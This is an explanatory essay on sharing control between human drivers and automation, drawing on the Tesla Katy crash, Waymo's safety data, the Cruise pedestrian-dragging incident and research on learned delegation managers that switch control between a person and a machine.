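NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, in clear weather and daylight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Tesla's account that he kept the pedal down even after the impact, and reports that police said he was not drunk. He said the car had been in self-driving mode. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that police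 arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July and that he had not entered a plea by mid-July.

Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI said FSD was not engaged at the time of the crash. The NTSB wrote that the driver had engaged it and then overridden it. The two accounts may describe the same events, but the NTSB has not said what FSD was still controlling, if anything. It also has not determined the probable cause or explained why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake, which would mean he misjudged where his foot was rather than what was on the road.

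Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) draws the natural conclusion that the software did not cause the car to speed up. But if the driver and the software are to back each other up, we also need to explain why the car followed the driver's command to accelerate. Accelerating from 30 to 73 mph at 5 metres per second squared takes nearly four seconds, which is a long time for software to detect a house at the end of the road.

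The usual argument for letting people overrule the machine is that they may know something it doesn't and are responsible for the result. The 737 MAX crashes support this argument. In Katy, however, the same rule meant that the machine carried out an instruction that almost no driver could have had a good reason to give.

The threshold suggests a rule based on the action rather than on who wants it. Refusing full acceleration on a short residential street usually does a driver little harm, so the machine needs only modest evidence of danger to refuse. Preventing a driver from braking could easily kill someone, so the machine should almost never do it. Tesla already accepts part of this reasoning. Its list of safety features includes one that counters pressing the wrong pedal and another that limits acceleration towards an obstacle at low speed. Investigators have not said whether either feature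 activated in Katy.

A rule that lets either party slow the car would suit most streets, but it needs exceptions. A driver stuck on a level crossing with a train coming may have to accelerate through a barrier that the software classifies as an obstacle. On a motorway, a sudden stop can be as dangerous as carrying on. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers have no equally safe default when the software's output conflicts with the pilots' judgment.

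## The case for relying on no person at all

Companies such as Waymo avoid the question of who should have final control by removing the driver. They argue that people whose only job is to watch will eventually stop watching, so a car that depends on its driver to intervene when it fails is unsafe. The designers must therefore make the car handle its own perception failures, either by driving on safely or by stopping.

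### Google's trials with employees

In 2013, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, was developing a system much like today's partial automation. Google lent it to a handful of employees with long highway commutes. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, they could take their hands off the wheel but agreed to watch the road at all times, and they knew that cameras in the car would film them. The cameras recorded people texting, putting on make-up and using a laptop. Business Insider reported that one employee fell asleep at about 55 mph (89 km/h) and that Google stopped developing the system.

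Google had planned to sound an alert whenever the driver needed to take over, but concluded from the videos that this was unsafe. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*.

The trial lasted only a few weeks, and the published accounts give no crash rates and come from a company that sells the alternative. Still, the employees had promised to pay attention and knew about the cameras, so not knowing the rules cannot explain their behavior. A system that warns drivers as soon as they look away might have worked better.

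Waymo later had the same problem with a professional test driver. Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* reports that one of the company's minivans hit the median of a California freeway in June 2018 after the driver, who was alone, apparently dozed off. He unknowingly switched off the self-driving software by touching the accelerator, and he did not respond to a bell or a second alert.

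### What replaces the driver

A driverless car has backups other than a person. Its cameras, lidar and radar cover much of the same area, so one sensor may detect what another misses. The company operating the car also limits where and when it drives, and can keep it out of conditions in which it perceives poorly. For example, the five areas in Waymo's safety figures get very little snow.

If the software detects a fault, it tries to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop somewhere out of the way. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked faults in five grades. With the two mildest, the car could finish its trip, under stricter limits if necessary. With the third, it pulled over and parked. If it lost part of its main driving system, a backup slowed it gradually and steered it clear of places such as intersections. If it lost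 the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

Despite the name, a minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest possible risk. SAE International's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. A car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance, and one that pulls over must detect what is around or under it. The car also makes this stop only if its software detects a problem, so a dead camera will usually trigger it, but a pedestrian whom working sensors miss will not.

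The companies also employ remote staff. Waymo says its cars can contact a person for more information in unusual situations. That person might look at the camera images and tell a waiting car whether a row of cones closes the lane. Waymo says this help contributes to its ability to expand safely, so its safety record depends on both the cars and the remote staff.

Remote staff can do almost nothing in the last seconds before a crash. Even an attentive driver takes about 1.5 seconds to respond, and a remote worker must first connect to the car and then rely on video that may arrive late. Remote staff can help much more once the car has stopped, if it stays stopped until they respond.

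### Waymo's injury record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
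|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each result. They are calculated from the number of crashes that Waymo's percentages imply, using a standard formula for random counts that Waymo also uses for its crash rates. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only about 3 crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo has not driven far enough to measure a separate rate for deaths.

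The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also adjust for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of injury crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

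Pedestrians benefited even more than people in general. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, and human drivers would have had about 93. The reduction was smallest in rear-end crashes, at 48 percent. These include crashes where another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which better perception in the Waymo can do little to prevent.

The best outside check on Waymo's own analysis is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction that Waymo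 found.

IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven too few miles for the figure to mean much. IIHS also relied on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage, though a company that hides crashes from NHTSA takes a serious legal risk. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

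### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many of the cars in it are old. Critics can fairly say that this benchmark is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive. That reply is sound if a robotaxi replaces an average driver, but the benefit is probably smaller if it replaces a careful one.

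The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars people drive seems to explain little of the difference.

The correction for unreported crashes is also uncertain, because the 32 percent is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. But without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

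Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers convincingly that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not the car is carrying anyone, show a similar reduction. Its answer on driving conditions is weaker, because the available mileage data do not let it adjust for the time of day. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so the comparison could favour either Waymo or human drivers, depending on when Waymo's cars are busiest.

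Some safety advocates call the data incomplete (Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*). One gap affects the most impressive figure, the reduction in serious-injury crashes. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and lists a case as unknown if it cannot get the report. Three additional serious-injury crashes would double the total, although the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

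Together, these objections could shrink Waymo's advantage but are unlikely to remove it. Waymo's record is much better evidence than Tesla's figures for supervised driving, because Waymo publishes the underlying data and IIHS has reached a similar result. The record applies to one company's cars, mostly on city streets in mild climates.

### School buses and blocked streets

A car can also endanger people without hitting anyone. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall in December.

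The update may not have worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, which is encouraging but does not prove the violations have stopped. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

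Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could make a car pass a school bus after slowing or stopping for it. This suggests the cars often detect the bus but then misinterpret its signals or misjudge how long to wait, though NHTSA is still looking for the cause.

Robotaxis that stop when they are unsure can also cause harm without crashing. In July 2026, NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking emergency crews and wanted changes by the end of that month (WTAG, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026). San Francisco had complained about traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026). If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death does not appear in Waymo's crash figures.

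### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman reconstructed the crash from them, and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

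The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
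|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
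| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Its software detects a fault in the wheels' movement |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The software's next action after a collision depended partly on where the impact had occurred. The car had to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but could pull over after a side collision. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

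A second error then set the car moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop.

One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because her body was holding back a wheel and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

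Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It also wrote that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before the second collision could have prevented it. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before the second collision. Koopman adds that the robotaxi had sped up while she was crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. He also says that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

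The investigators and Koopman agree about the dragging. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A person in the driver's seat would probably have been safer than the fallback, at least for the injuries caused by the dragging.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them recalled seeing her thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their guidance before moving. Cruise had reason to clear the lane quickly, because its stranded cars had blocked traffic and angered the city. But a short wait does little harm. If needlessly blocking a lane for a minute does 1 unit of harm and dragging someone does 999, then by the threshold formula for emergency braking, waiting is better whenever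 the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 1 in 1,000. After a collision with something that may be a person, that chance is surely higher.

Cruise's handling of the aftermath probably did the company more damage than the crash. On 3 October, its staff met regulators without mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had played or tried to play a video that showed it, and that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The firm was still reviewing documents, but the evidence it had seen did not establish that the staff had meant to mislead the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. NHTSA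 also opened an inquiry that October into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, so the inquiry no longer concerns cars in service.

Cruise said its cars had never before injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have injured about two over that distance. Even a record with no pedestrian injuries would therefore have been weak evidence that Cruise's cars were safer around pedestrians than human drivers, and it could not have shown how the cars would behave with a person underneath them.

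## The case for giving control to whoever perceives better

Partial automation and driverless operation both fix in advance who has control, although neither people nor machines always perceive better. A delegation manager would instead give control to whichever is more likely to perceive the hazard, and could switch control a minute later.

Such a manager makes a difference only when exactly one of the two perceives the hazard. Suppose again that a driver misses 1 hazard in 100, the machine misses 5 in 100, and their misses are unrelated. Out of 10,000 hazards, only the person would detect 495, only the machine would detect 95, and both would miss 5. A manager that always chose correctly would miss only those 5. One that chose at random would miss about 300, three times as many as the person driving alone. To beat the person alone, the manager would have to choose correctly in more than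 84 percent of the 590 cases where the choice matters.

A manager takes over the supervising driver's job of judging when the machine is failing, and it must also judge when the person is failing.

### Where the idea came from

The simplest way for software to share decisions with a person is to hand over any case where its confidence is low, which researchers call rejection learning. Another method, learning to defer, also takes into account how well the person handles that kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) compared the two and found that, for any given share of cases handed over, learning to defer produced more accurate decisions. By the same reasoning, a machine that sees poorly in fog shouldn't hand control to a driver who sees even less.

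Learning to defer usually assigns one decision at a time. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) points out that in a longer task the question of who should have control recurs, and the answer can change. In a car, each choice of driver also affects the car's speed and position at the next choice.

Algorithmic triage applies the idea to sequences of decisions. A program learns which decisions to leave to a person, within a set level of automation. Some related methods also penalize the use of each party and every change of control, so that the program switches only when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

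Other researchers treated changes of control as part of planning a journey. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) combines a route planner with a more detailed model of each handover, and sets out the conditions needed to guarantee that whoever has control can act competently. The planner in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) simulates the car's decisions in advance to find situations the car could not handle reliably. It can then prepare the person for a handover or find a course of action that avoids one.

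In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) had the machine learn its own limits from the help people gave it. They define its "true competence" as roughly the highest level of autonomy it can handle without a person overriding it. Their method estimates only the machine's ability, but a delegation manager must compare that ability with the person's.

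### How the manager chooses a driver

In 2023, Fuchs and colleagues built a manager that directly compares how well the person and the machine perceive. They tested it in a simulation, with a program in place of the human driver. Both simulated drivers followed the same driving rules and differed only in what they could detect.

At each step, which lasts about a tenth of a second, the manager receives two overhead images of the car's surroundings. One shows what the person can perceive and the other what the machine can perceive, with any fog, darkness or blocked areas drawn in. A separate image network for each driver turns that driver's image into a list of numbers. The manager adds context features, such as the weather, the light and the distance to the goal.

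All of this goes into a Deep Q-Network, a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate the total reward that will follow each choice. It produces one estimate for the person and one for the machine, and the manager gives control to the driver with the higher estimate.

The manager receives a single reward at the end of each trip:

*R* = 100 − *s* − *d* if the car reaches its goal

*R* = −100 − *s* − *d* if it does not

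Here *s* is the number of steps and *d* is the number of times the manager changed the driver and changed back at the next step. Fuchs and colleagues chose a single reward so that they wouldn't have to decide in advance which choices were good in which situations. The manager had to learn that from how whole trips ended.

A successful trip of 167 steps with no immediate reversals scores −67, and a crash after 84 steps scores −184. Even good trips score below zero because they take more than 100 steps. A safe trip of 290 steps would score −190, which is worse than the crash. The trips in the tests were too short for this to matter much, but on longer trips a quick crash could score higher than a slow, safe arrival.

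### How the simulation impairs each driver

The simulator shows cars as rectangles on a flat map. Each car follows a fixed path and can only speed up or slow down, so a driver avoids a collision by detecting the other car and slowing for it. The other cars don't try to avoid the managed car.

A mask is a rectangle that hides part of a driver's surroundings, as a blind spot or a broken sensor might. If a mask covers half of another car, the chance of detecting it falls by half. Fuchs and colleagues placed one mask ahead of the driver's car. A small mask at the far edge of the driver's view usually did no harm, while a large one could hide another car until it was too late to slow down.

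To simulate fog, the program blends the clear image with grey. The share of the clear image that remains at distance *x* is:

*f*(*x*) = *e*^(−*x*/*α*), where *α* = −*δ* / ln *γ*

The researchers set the thickness of the fog by choosing a distance *δ* and the share *γ* of the clear image that remains at that distance. If 20 percent remains at 50 metres, *α* is −50 / ln 0.2, or about 31 metres. At 25 metres, 45 percent remains, and at 100 metres only 4 percent. The simulator multiplies the chance of detecting a car by the share that remains at the car's distance, so a car 25 metres away would have a 45 percent chance of detection, or about 22 percent if a mask also hid half of it.

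The simulator measures distance in pixels, but the formula has the same form as the one for light passing through real fog. An *α* of 31 metres corresponds to visibility of about 93 metres.

The night model uses the same formula with black in place of grey. The driver still sees normally in a widening area in front of the car, which represents the headlights.

Fuchs and colleagues also gave the machine a form of colour blindness, to imitate software that fails to separate an object from its background. The machine is more likely to miss a car whose colour is close to one chosen "blind" colour. For two colours with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, the difference is:

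√((2 + *r*/256) Δ*R*² + 4 Δ*G*² + (2 + (255 − *r*)/256) Δ*B*²)

Here *r* is the average of the two red values, and Δ*R*, Δ*G* and Δ*B* are the differences in red, green and blue. Fog can make this problem worse. Suppose the machine's blind colour is the same grey as the fog. In clear air, a bright red car differs from that grey by 485, out of a possible 765. In the example fog, the car looks mostly grey at 50 metres, and the difference falls to 98.

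In the main fog and night tests, the fog or darkness impaired only the person's view, while a mask impaired the machine's. In one further test, fog dimmed the person's view and shifted the colours in the machine's. Every test included cases where both, only the person, only the machine, or neither could perceive well enough to avoid a collision.

### What the trained manager achieved

The trained manager had no avoidable collisions under any of the conditions at either a four-way intersection or a T-intersection. That includes two tests in which Fuchs and colleagues added random errors to the manager's information about the fog or darkness.

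Fuchs and colleagues compared it with a manager that picked a driver at random every 10 to 40 steps. The random manager had as many as 26 avoidable collisions in one case. The paper doesn't state the number of test trips, but the random manager's scores imply about 50 per case, so in the worst cases roughly half of the trips ended in an avoidable collision. That is about the rate to expect if chance decided who was driving at the critical moment. The random manager usually did better when it chose every 10 steps, probably because switching more often gave the driver who could see control for at least part of the approach.

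The rewards also differed widely. At the four-way intersection in fog, when only the machine could perceive well enough, the trained manager averaged −25, while the random manager averaged −98 when it chose every 40 steps. Fuchs and colleagues report largest gaps of 127 percent at the T-intersection and 390 percent at the four-way intersection. The second percentage is larger mainly because a good trip scores about −25 at the four-way intersection and −67 at the T-intersection, so the same loss of points is a larger percentage.

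The trained manager still changed drivers often in some tests. The table shows the average number of changes per trip, excluding immediate reversals and trips where neither driver could perceive well enough.

| What impaired the person | What impaired the machine | Changes at the T-intersection | Changes at the four-way intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Mask | 1–6 | 1–5 |
| Fog | Mask | 5–11 | 0–2 |
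| Darkness | Mask | 14–22 | 8–20 |
| Mask | Colour blindness | 4–12 | 1–6 |
| Fog | Fog and colour blindness | 22–31 | 0–1 |

At the T-intersection with fog affecting both drivers, the manager switched between them up to 31 times in less than 20 seconds and made up to 17 immediate reversals, which no real driver could cope with. The highest figures came from trips on which both drivers could perceive well enough, so none of the changes was necessary. The manager's estimates for the two drivers were probably almost equal, so a tiny change in the images could change its choice. The reward also penalised only immediate reversals. Fuchs and colleagues suggest penalising every change, and expect that this would not make collisions more likely.

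These results show that a program can learn to recognise which driver has the worse view, but not that changing drivers during a trip is useful. Whichever driver could avoid the collision at the start could still do so at the end, so choosing correctly once would have been enough. The manager did this in the main fog test at the four-way intersection when only the machine could perceive well enough. The scores in many tests also hardly varied from trip to trip, which suggests that the trips were very similar. A perfect record on them is weaker evidence than the same record on varied roads.

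When neither driver could perceive well enough, most trips ended in a crash whatever the manager did. The main exception was one of the tests with random errors, where the scores were much better. Fuchs and colleagues think the errors changed the car's timing, so it sometimes missed the other car by luck.

### A manager that waits for a safety limit

*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) redesigned the manager to interfere less. The manager chooses a driver at the start of the trip and then does nothing until the car crosses a safety limit, for example by speeding or getting too close to another car. It then chooses again and may keep the same driver.

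They call this arrangement an intervening Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a set of situations, the choices available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards. The intervening version separates situations where the car is within its limits and the current driver keeps driving from those where the car has crossed a limit or the trip has ended. The manager observes only the start of the trip and the second group, so it has far fewer situations to learn about.

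To compare two drivers, the manager needs to estimate where each one's turn is likely to end. For a given driver, let the table *Q* contain the probabilities of moving from one ordinary situation to another in a single step, and let *R* contain the probabilities of moving from an ordinary situation to one that ends the turn. The probabilities of each possible ending are then:

*B* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ *R*

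*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Suppose there is only one ordinary situation, and at each step a driver has a 90 percent chance of carrying on safely, an 8 percent chance of getting too close to another car and a 2 percent chance of reaching the goal. The driver's turn lasts 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 steps, on average. It ends too close to another car with probability 10 × 0.08, or 80 percent, and at the goal with probability 20 percent. If another driver has a 3 percent chance per step of getting too close and a 7 percent chance of reaching the goal, that driver's turn ends too close to another car 30 percent of the time and at the goal 70 percent of the time, so the manager should choose that driver.

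Nobody knows these probabilities for a real driver. The manager learns from practice trips which choices lead to good outcomes, without calculating the probabilities.

*Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) gives the simplest version of the new reward. A manager that has to intervene *ρ* times receives 1 − tanh(*νρ*) if the trip reaches the goal and −tanh(*νρ*) if it doesn't. The value of tanh(*νρ*) rises from 0 towards 1 as interventions increase, and *ν* sets how quickly. If *ν* is 0.1, a successful trip scores 0.80 with two interventions and 0.24 with ten. An unsuccessful trip with two interventions scores −0.20.

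This solves the problem with the earlier reward. A successful trip always scores above zero and a failed one never does, so a slow or clumsy success still scores higher than a crash. The driving version weights the limits differently, with 5 for speeding, 20 for getting too close and 75 for a collision.

### Distracted drivers and mixed impairments

The driving tests used a four-way intersection without traffic lights, where the managed car had to avoid two other cars while turning left, turning right or going straight. Each result came from 250 test trips, again with a simulated person.

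In one test, the person was completely distracted and detected no other cars, while the machine detected every car within its range. The manager learned to rely on the machine, and the pair completed as many trips as the machine did alone but no more, which is the best result anyone could expect when the person detects no other cars.

A manager adds more when the two drivers make different mistakes. In another test, darkness impaired the person, who could still see every car in the headlights, whatever its colour. The machine could detect cars outside the headlights but tended to miss those of one colour. By switching between them, the manager completed 54 percent more right turns and 175 percent more left turns than the better driver alone. Unlike the 2023 tests, this one shows a benefit from changing drivers during a trip.

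The abstract gives the largest gain over the better driver as 187 percent, but the detailed results give that figure for the comparison with a random manager. Either way, the gain was large partly because the drivers were bad. A pair can complete at most 100 percent of its trips, so a gain of 175 percent means that the better driver completed at most 36 percent of the left turns alone. Real drivers complete almost all of their left turns, so a manager could improve on them much less.

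If the manager waits for a safety limit to be reached before switching drivers, it may also act too late. The simulated drivers tried to stay at least 10 metres from other cars, and the manager's limits were similar. At the top speed of 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h), a car slowing at 1.8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the manager waited until a stopped car was 10 metres ahead, even a driver who could see perfectly would hit it. The limit must therefore leave room for the new driver to act, but an earlier limit also means more interventions.

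### Drivers who differ in caution

A manager can only choose among the drivers it has. The second 2024 paper tested a case where all the drivers could do the task but some were more cautious than others.

The drivers were programs that moved one square at a time through small mazes, where entering certain squares counted as failure. During training, Fuchs and colleagues penalised some drivers for going near those squares, which taught them to take longer, safer routes. The manager intervened when a driver came within a certain number of squares of failure, a limit set for the manager itself. Each trip's score was the number of squares travelled plus the number of interventions, so lower scores were better.

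In one maze, a cautious driver might take 18 steps and need no intervention. A bolder driver might finish in 14 steps but come close enough to a failure square to trigger one intervention, which brings the total to 15. The table gives average scores over 50 trips in that maze.

| Distance at which the manager intervenes | One driver with no caution, one with low caution | One driver with medium caution, one with high caution | Best possible score |
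|---|---|---|---|
| 0 squares | 14.9 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| 1 square | 15.5 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 squares | 18.5 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| 3 squares | 21.0 | 23.0 | 21.0 |

The manager came close to the best possible score with the bolder pair. It did not with the cautious pair, because neither of those drivers would take the short route and the manager could not make them. In the other two mazes, most scores matched the best possible score or came within about half a point of it.

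Every driver in these tests could reach the goal safely without help, so the tests measured efficiency, not accident prevention. In an earlier maze experiment, reported in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti let some drivers move two or three squares at once, and the manager learned to use them despite the difference. This matters for real cars because a person and a machine seldom brake or steer in the same way.

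### Putting a price on each change of control

Later work deals more directly with the drawbacks of changing drivers. The method in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) penalizes each handover and allows for the possibility that the person won't step in when they should. It also gives the person more authority, because the machine cannot take control without the person's agreement, whereas the manager that Fuchs and colleagues designed can remove control from either driver.

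Suppose the machine is driving, and having the person drive instead would save an amount *D* in future costs. Taking over costs the person *h*, in effort and distraction. If the machine asks for the handover, that costs a further *a*, but the handover is certain. If the machine doesn't ask, the person takes over with probability *p*. On average, relying on the person to step in unasked is then worth *pD* − *h*, and asking is worth *D* − *h* − *a*. Relying on the person is worthwhile, and at least as good as asking, when:

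*h*/*p* ≤ *D* ≤ *a*/(1 − *p*)

A value of *D* can satisfy both conditions only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*). If *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, that minimum is 60 percent. When a person is less likely than that to step in, the system should alert them or ask for a handover. A tired or overconfident driver might fall below the minimum, though an alert one would usually be above it.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a target height. The simulated person corrected errors quickly but incurred a high penalty, while the machine worked more slowly and incurred a lower one. Over 1,000 runs, their method had an average total penalty of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for the person alone and 45.6 for the machine alone. A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target state, had a penalty of 55.3.

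The simpler rule did worse than never switching control, because it ignored both the downside of switching and the chance that the person wouldn't respond. Any manager that waits until a limit is reached may have the same problem, but this was not a direct test of the 2024 driving manager, which learns whom to choose at the limit and can leave the current driver in control. The drone test also gave the new method the exact probability that the person would step in, which a real system would have to estimate.

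*Flip-Team* (2026) applies the same approach to a simulated car keeping to its lane. The approach reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65 percent compared with the machine alone. But the person alone reduced it by 17.64 percent, so adding the machine and the switching rule improved on the person by only about 1 percent.

A manager might also do better if it accounted for changes in each driver's performance over time. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026) write in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that existing methods of learning to defer assume a person's performance stays the same. Their method includes the person's accumulated workload, so it can send fewer decisions to someone who is likely to be tired. It outperformed earlier methods on several datasets and also worked for people whose fatigue patterns were new to it.

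Machine errors can also come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write code and do other multi-step tasks. In two sets of recordings, they predicted errors better when they took earlier errors into account. They then designed a manager that uses recent errors to decide when a person should take control and when to hand it back. In simulations, it did better than leaving either the person or the agent in charge throughout. If driving errors also cluster, a car's manager could likewise favour the person after the software has lost track of several vehicles.

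Another way to avoid abrupt handovers is not to choose a single driver. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) combines both steering commands:

steering angle = (1 − *σ*) × person's command + *σ* × machine's command

The machine's share of control, *σ*, rises when the person and the machine steer in the same direction. When they steer in opposite directions, the person's command dominates. The method doesn't depend on working out who perceives better, which is also its weakness. If the machine steers away from a motorcycle that the driver hasn't noticed, the disagreement gives the driver more control.

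### What the case assumes

The case for a delegation manager rests mainly on four assumptions, which the simulations build in and real roads may not satisfy.

**The manager has good information about what each driver can perceive.** In the 2023 tests, it received pictures of both drivers' views with the fog and blocked areas already marked. In a real car, a camera can record where the human driver looks, but not what the driver notices. The 2024 manager needs less information about the drivers, but it must still measure the distance to other cars. In a real car, it would probably use the machine driver's sensors, so if those sensors missed a stopped vehicle, the manager might not detect that the car was too close. If the manager had separate, better sensors, the car could use them to brake without changing drivers.

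Fuchs and colleagues assume that both drivers stay as aware as they can, so a person is always ready to take over and can act at the next step. By contrast, *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) models people who have just taken over as having only a partial and unreliable view of the road. Real drivers may also object to how the system shares control. In a driving simulator study by George and colleagues, people felt less in control when the automation resisted their steering or seemed to have different intentions.

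Bad conditions often impair only one of the two drivers, the person or the machine. The main fog and night tests did not impair the machine's perception, but real fog impairs cameras and lidar too. When fog hides a vehicle from both drivers, the manager that assigns control has no better driver to choose.

**The rewards penalize all collisions equally.** The 2023 reward subtracts the same amount for a crash at walking pace as for one at full speed, and the 2024 driving reward gives every collision the same weight. Training with these rewards therefore doesn't teach a manager to choose a minor collision over a fatal one. None of the driving tests included pedestrians.

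## Do both fail at once, and can a failure be noticed in time?

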